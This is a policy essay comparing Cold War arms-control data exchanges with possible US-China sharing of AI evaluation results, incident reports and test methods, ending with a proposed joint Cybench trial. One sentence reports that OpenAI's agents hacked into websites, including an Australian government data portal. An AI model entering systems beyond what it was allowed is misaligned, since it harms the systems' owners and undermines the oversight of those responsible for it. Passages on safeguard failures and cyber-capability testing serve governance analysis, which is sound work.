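The American figures came from "national technical means" of verification, the treaties' term for each side's own equipment for monitoring the other from outside its territory. These were mainly satellites that photographed missile sites and receivers that picked up telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends during a test flight. Smith said that before satellites the Americans had been "flying blind". Satellites also broke a deadlock, because Washington no longer had to insist on inspecting Soviet sites in person.

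This monitoring worked better with the other side's cooperation. In SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal weapons from it. The Federation of American Scientists says they also agreed not to encrypt telemetry when doing so would impede verification.

SALT II also came with a signed table of both sides' forces as of November 1, 1978, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The table's main categories appear here, with totals added.

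| Category | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers of land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers of submarine-based missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

Moscow had signed official figures under which it would have had to cut more than the United States. The treaty's first ceiling was 2,400 launchers and bombers, so the Soviet Union would have had to remove 104. The ceiling was then to fall to 2,250, which would have required total cuts of 254 on the Soviet side and 34 on the American side.

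The United States wanted agreed data so that both sides would apply the treaty's rules in the same way. It did not rely on the table to verify the treaty, since it could count for itself. Some missiles carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. A launcher might look the same in a satellite photograph whether its missile had one warhead or ten, so the photograph couldn't settle which category the launcher belonged to. The two sides therefore agreed that once anyone had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them.

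Later agreements involved exchanging more information. The SALT II signatories had already accepted that a successor might need cooperative measures beyond each side's own monitoring. START I, the 1991 treaty whose text Equipo Nizkor reproduces, required reductions and included a memorandum of agreed data. For its successor, New START, the American and Russian presidents planned data exchanges, notifications and inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). National technical means made the first agreements possible and remained a check on what each side declared, but the declarations were still necessary.

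Agreed data didn't protect SALT II from politics, though. President Carter asked the Senate to delay the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it was never ratified. Both sides said they would observe it anyway, but Reagan accused Moscow of violations and dropped the limits in 1986. The alleged violations included encrypting telemetry, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

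Counting weapons also revealed little about what either side meant to do with them. At the 1994 conference, Dobrynin called it ironic that neither country had intended a first strike, and thought many disputes could have ended "on the spot" if both had known this. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, saw the problem differently. He hadn't expected a surprise attack in peacetime, but feared that Soviet leaders in a crisis might decide they were better off striking first. A sincere peacetime promise not to strike first would not have removed that fear.

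### How well the comparison fits AI

A model's abilities are much harder to measure consistently than the number of launchers in a missile field, because two honest testers may score the same model differently. A shared table of AI capabilities would need to record the prompts, software, token budget and filters behind each score, or the two governments would soon be arguing about those settings.

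The dispute over the Backfire bomber is a closer match. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether it was a heavy bomber that should count towards the SALT limit. A study posted by the Nautilus Institute (2012) covers the dispute from the first SALT talks through the Ford and Carter administrations. Counting the aircraft more accurately would not have ended the argument, because a bomber's range depends on its load, its speed and whether it refuels in flight. A model's hacking ability similarly depends on its tools and the number of attempts.

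Negotiators could adapt the rule for missiles with several warheads by counting a model as capable of an attack once it has completed that attack in any test under agreed conditions. Kimi K3 would then count as able to take over a small simulated network, because it succeeded once in ten attempts. This rule would overstate how reliably some models can carry out an attack, but the two sides would not have to argue about success rates.

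Foreign testers can download an open-weight model and run it. American intelligence had less access to the Soviet SS-9 missile, which it could photograph but not test-fire. Closed models are harder to study than missile silos were, because a developer can refuse access, whereas American satellites could pass over silos without Soviet permission.

The imbalance in openness has also reversed, at least for the models themselves. Smith complained that Moscow could read about American weapons in budget hearings and magazines, while the Soviet Union published nothing it wanted to hide. China now has less access to American models than the United States has to Chinese ones, so it may have more to gain from exchanging data about models than the Soviet Union thought it had from exchanging data about missiles.

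SALT II's ban on encrypting the telemetry needed for verification could also have an AI counterpart. An agreement could give foreign testers access, during agreed tests, to the reasoning text that American developers increasingly obscure. The companies would want assurance that nobody would use the text to train a competitor, which was less of a concern with missile telemetry.

AI data would also go out of date sooner. The SALT II table was more than seven months old when Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty, and the two sides planned to update it at regular meetings. In a similar period, US developers went from GPT-5 to models that CAISI scored more than 400 points higher. Verifying agreed reductions would be harder still, because observers can watch a country dismantle a launcher, but nobody can prove that every copy of a downloaded model is gone.

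## Can publication replace a structured exchange between the two governments?

American and Soviet arms negotiators had a regular forum for arguing about their figures, but American and Chinese officials have only recently begun to build one for AI, and so far it consists mostly of announcements.

### Announcements and meetings

| Date | Announced | Known to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2024 | | Officials discussed AI in Geneva |
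| May 2026 | A new government dialogue on AI | The presidents discussed AI in Beijing |
| September 20, 2026 | | Officials discussed AI in New York |
| September 25, 2026 | Further talks by November and a channel for reporting incidents | No sign yet that the channel is working |
| November 10, 2026 | An expected exchange of best practices for testing models before release | No known exchange |
| November 19, 2026 | Human control of major military decisions, by the American account | The presidents met in Shenzhen |
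| November 27, 2026 | Another round of the dialogue | No known report of the meeting |

Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) praised the Geneva talks but cited experts who said American "hegemony" was undermining cooperation. Later that year the two countries agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. They held no more formal talks on AI risks before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. After that visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminal groups. He thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

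The New York meeting was part of a round of trade talks led by Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI discussion in one sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Economic officials therefore lead the channel on both sides, and they would need help from people who test models to compare any results.

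The White House announced the September agreement in a fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's November 10 speech didn't settle whether the channel was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The promise to exchange testing practices comes from the same speech, in which Bessent said only that "we also expect" to do so, The Straits Times reported. China doesn't seem to have made a matching statement.

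After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff (2026). Neither account, as Rediff gives it, mentions model testing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

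The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed November 27 for the next round of the AI dialogue. That meeting would be the first chance to see whether China shares Bessent's expectation about testing.

### What an exchange could carry

Public evaluations already supply some of what the two governments might want from each other.

| Information | Do public evaluations supply it? |
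|---|---|
| Capability of released models | Mostly, and more fully for Chinese models |
| Capability of unreleased models | No |
| Safeguard failures in detail | Only in part |
| Biological and cyber thresholds | Chinese institutions publish their own, but there are no shared ones |
| Incidents | No |
| Test methods | Largely, except for private benchmarks and some settings |
| Repairs | Rarely |

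Washington would gain little by asking Beijing for scores on released Chinese models, because it can download most of them and test them itself. Beijing has more to gain from asking for scores on American models, although CAISI's reports already include scores for several of them with their filters off.

Neither government publishes anything comparable for unreleased models, where a warning would do the most good. Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin on November 24 that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan would cover part of this. Officials could explain how they test a model before release without revealing what they found. Exchanging the results would be much harder, because a score could reveal a company's commercial advantage or a military one.

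The clearest reason for a confidential exchange is to share the details of safeguard failures. CAISI can't publish the biology questions that GLM-5.2 answered, and Z.ai can't do much to fix its safeguards without them.

The two governments need to agree on risk thresholds more than they need to publish them. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI publish the levels at which they think a developer should add protections or stop. CAISI's reports compare models with one another but don't set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. These approaches could lead to different conclusions from the same result. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, which a tester could reasonably treat as an early warning or as evidence that the model had already crossed a threshold. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, put this problem first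 on its agenda for the talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"). It argued that the two sides can't coordinate until they agree on what counts as a major risk.

Governments can't use benchmarks to report incidents to each other. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if agents got into American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it's unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

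Wang Zhiyuan, in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, retells a CNN report about an AI error in the spring of 2026. A chatbot used by American military analysts wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst spotted the error. CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, and Wang suggests that it helped produce the incident channel. The timing is weak evidence, since the presidents had agreed to hold AI talks in May and neither government has linked the two. But the case is a good example of what a channel would be for, because Beijing could not have learned from even a perfect set of public evaluations why American forces were approaching its ship.

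The incident channel will be of little use until the two sides settle what it covers. Washington proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Wang reports a disagreement over who would decide whether an incident is serious enough, and says China insists on equal treatment. Yuyuan Tantian also wants deadlines for reporting, rules on what information to share, and consequences for a side that doesn't report.

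Test methods are the easiest thing to share through publication, because the main tools are already public. But neither government has a full account of how the other uses them, including how hard the other's testers try to get the best performance from a model.

Public evaluations rarely cover repairs. AI Safety in China carried an item on October 29 headed "Kimi curbs cyber offense", about three months after British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from writing exploits. The timing is consistent with Moonshot AI having acted on the finding, but nothing else is known to connect the two. In a structured exchange, CAISI could ask whether they were connected.

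### What agreed methods add between allies

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 suggests what two governments gain when their institutes agree on methods. UK AISI and CAISI allowed both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network, so Kimi K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2 can't be due to a larger budget. The institutes could also compare Kimi K3's one success with earlier tests, in which four publicly released closed models completed the same attack.

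The two institutes jointly published one set of figures and one list of limitations. One limitation was that the network's designers had deliberately built in a path for the attacker. When the institutes tested GLM-5.2 separately, they published different estimates of how far it lagged in cyber capabilities, and readers had to work out whether the difference came from the model or the method.

Agreed methods can still produce wrong results, because two institutes that share tasks and software also share any mistakes in them. Separate tests might expose those mistakes.

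The allies could also compare Kimi K3 with American closed models whose filters were off. If a Chinese institute joined such a test, either American companies would have to give it similar access or it would have to accept the American scores on trust. A joint test of only open-weight models would avoid this problem but leave out the models Beijing knows least about.

### A network without China

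Other governments' testing institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST has announced the network's list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with nine countries and the European Union as its first members. China was not among them and doesn't appear to have joined since.

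CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, could represent the country in an exchange. It dates from February 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), but would probably need a member or partner to run any tests.

Neither government seems likely to push for China to join the network. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Chinese testers can still read the network's published list of practices, but they have no say in its contents.

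Unofficial meetings, known as Track II dialogues, fill part of the gap. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 between China and Western countries. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* describes one of them, which brings together American and Chinese experts on AI in national security. Participants can try out ideas that officials aren't ready to propose, but they can't commit either government to handing over a test result.

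### What Chinese experts want from the dialogue

The newsletter *AI Safety in China* collected the views of several Chinese experts around the time of the May summit. It cautions that these views don't represent official policy, though they help shape the debate in China.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She wants the two countries to work on narrow subjects where both face the same risk. Her examples include technical exchanges on safety evaluation, agreement on terminology, and exercises where both sides work through the same AI emergency, together or in parallel. She also warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

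Her colleague Sun Chenghao would start from the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. He wants other nuclear powers to join it, and he wants the United States and China to agree on "red lines" and more detailed ways of assessing risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, supports a mutual exchange of evaluation methods, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But she said China would not accept a passive place in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". CAISI's evaluations are such a framework, since CAISI chooses the models, the tasks and the weight of each subject. Cai also wants the talks to stay focused on high-risk topics such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and doesn't want safety to become an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific contacts.

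An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, used Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how quickly AI risks are growing. Its authors think only China and the United States have the resources to lead an effective international response. They evidently don't need a Chinese government test of Mythos to believe the model matters.

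The experts disagree more about how ambitious the talks should be than about whether to hold them. Tsinghua CISS urged both governments to move quickly and with a clear purpose, and was encouraged by how leading developers in both countries now talk about preparing for more advanced AI. Yuyuan Tantian reported growing optimism among people involved in the talks. A source close to the Chinese negotiators told the outlet that there had been too little time in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specific problems in November.

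### The case for relying on publication

No senior American official is known to have said that CAISI's reports make an exchange unnecessary, but several hold views that would support that conclusion. Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Kratsios's warning about global governance would also be a reason to prefer information that doesn't commit Washington to anything. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, describes critics who go further and think that China has little incentive to make concessions in direct talks and benefits when long negotiations delay a change.

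The worry about getting nothing back is reasonable. American negotiators gave far more than they received in the first arms talks, and the experience Kimmel describes is no better. In 2015, Washington and Beijing promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. During the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on an emergency line, and the Chinese military didn't connect the call.

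The risk of leaking capability depends on what the two sides exchange. A private set of hacking tasks would help a rival train its models, and a successful attack method might be useful to its military. Sharing the rules for scoring a public benchmark would reveal almost nothing. Publication also leaks some information, since CAISI has published how well unfiltered American models can write exploits.

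Relying on publication would also leave Washington without an alternative if Chinese developers stopped releasing their weights. In October, however, AI Safety in China judged that China's new AI export controls did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

Even with full access to released models, CAISI couldn't learn about an unreleased one or find out overnight whether a cyberattack was an accident. Publication may be enough for finding out how far behind Chinese developers are, but not for preventing a crisis.

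### Publication as preparation

Kimmel proposes a working group that "begins with low-cost information sharing" and moves to closer technical cooperation. Public evaluations could supply much of the material for that first stage, although he doesn't single them out. Xiao's proposal for technical exchanges would need similar material.

The two countries' testers already share some measures, such as Cybench. These could help with a vocabulary problem that Kimmel raises. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting China from foreign threats, while an American might think of protecting users. Officials who disagree about what "secure" means can still agree on how many tasks a model solved, such as 16 of 40.

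Kimmel also asked 13 people to rate 12 possible subjects for the official dialogue, by how valuable talks would be and how likely they were to make progress. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or Track II dialogues. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every subject.

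When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading subjects included AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and misuse by non-state actors. The sample is tiny and came largely from his own contacts, so the exact ranking means little. But it does show a mismatch with the public evaluations, which are strongest on cyber capability, where the former officials saw hope mainly for joint defensive work. The evaluations are weaker on biology, which looks more promising for talks. CAISI has published a biology result that outsiders cannot check, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's results are from 2025.

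Publication has therefore best prepared the two governments to discuss benchmarks of hacking ability. If they start with biology, they will have to build most of the shared measures themselves.

### Publication as an irritant or an excuse

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argues that publicly presenting Chinese progress as the product of "illicit extraction", loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier", according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. He was criticising a policy memo from Anthropic, not CAISI's tests. The memo may have been the report that Fudan CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University, says Anthropic released during the May summit. That report warned that Chinese laboratories could use distillation and gaps in export controls to come within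 months of American models.

Triolo's argument fits the distillation dispute better than it fits a table of benchmark scores, but even in that dispute the evidence is mixed. American security agencies published their accusation on September 8, and Chinese officials still discussed AI in New York 12 days later. The accusation may have made the Chinese side less willing to discuss anything technical, but nobody outside the meeting can tell.

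A government could also use publications to avoid talking. If Congress asked what the administration was doing about dangerous Chinese models, officials could point to CAISI's reports and leave the incident channel unfinished. Kimmel thinks both governments may have reasons "to want to talk but do nothing", such as adding an item to a summit statement or looking responsible. There's no sign so far that either government has used evaluations this way. Bessent put testing on the agenda after CAISI had been publishing results for more than a year.

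Politicians could also use CAISI's estimates of China's lag to argue for or against the talks, and CAISI can't control which they choose. Bessent has said the United States can hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", according to ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve the talks. If so, a CAISI report that showed China catching up could weaken support for them. Carnegie Endowment (2026), however, argued before the May summit that talks were more necessary because Chinese models would soon have hacking abilities like those of Mythos and GPT-5.5 and pose similar risks.

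### A trial comparison

The two sides could begin with a test that doesn't require them to share secrets. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory would each run Cybench, whose tasks are public, on the same two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, such as DeepSeek's V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They would then compare the results. Both models are old by now, and anyone can download them. Neither government is known to have proposed this, but it resembles the parallel exercises that Xiao suggested, and it would meet Cai's objection because the two sides would choose the rules together.

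The two institutes would first agree on the exact model files, the benchmark version, the tools each model gets, and the limits on messages and tokens. Each institute would run the test on its own machines. Each would publish a cryptographic hash of its results before seeing the other's scores. The hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed the results. Both institutes would then release their scores and the records of each attempt on the same day.

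One attempt per task would not be enough to compare two institutes' results. CAISI reported that V3.1 solved 40% of Cybench. If every attempt at Cybench's 40 tasks had a 40% chance of success, two honest institutes that ran each task once could differ by up to about 21 percentage points by chance alone, at the usual 95% level. With ten attempts per task, that difference would fall to about seven points. A larger one would probably mean that the institutes had set something up differently, and the records would help them find out what.

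A second round could let each institute use whatever settings it thinks best. The difference between the two rounds would show how much a score depends on the tester's skill. Neither government can currently judge this from the other's reports.

This would be a structured exchange, though a very small one. The results would reach a named recipient, who could check them and would have to provide something in return. They would be weak evidence about today's risks, because both models are far behind the frontier and developers may have trained later models on Cybench. That matters less here than in an ordinary evaluation, because the purpose is to compare the testers.

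An institute with better techniques might hold them back in the second round to avoid teaching its rival, and the comparison would then understate what the models can do. The institutes could reduce this temptation by testing only older models, but not remove it. American officials would also have to decide whether CAISI may work with a laboratory backed by the Chinese government, and a congressional committee that wants Chinese models out of federal systems might well object.

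A politician could treat the scores as a contest. If gpt-oss beat V3.1, someone in Washington might announce another American victory, and Chinese officials would have less reason to approve a second trial. The institutes could agree to publish only how much their results for each model differed, without ranking the models. Anyone could still work out a ranking from the full records, so the institutes might have to keep those between themselves for a while.

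If the first trial succeeds, the two governments could present matching scores on an old hacking benchmark as proof of cooperation and put off the harder work on biology and incidents. They could guard against this by setting a date in advance for a second trial with harmless biological questions, which would test whether they can agree on what a correct and detailed answer looks like.

An unrelated dispute might also disrupt the trial. China suspended several dialogues with the United States, including talks on climate change, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan in 2022. But the trial wouldn't depend on a summit or a hotline. If one side withdrew halfway, the other could publish its results and settings, and a third institute could download the same models and finish the comparison.
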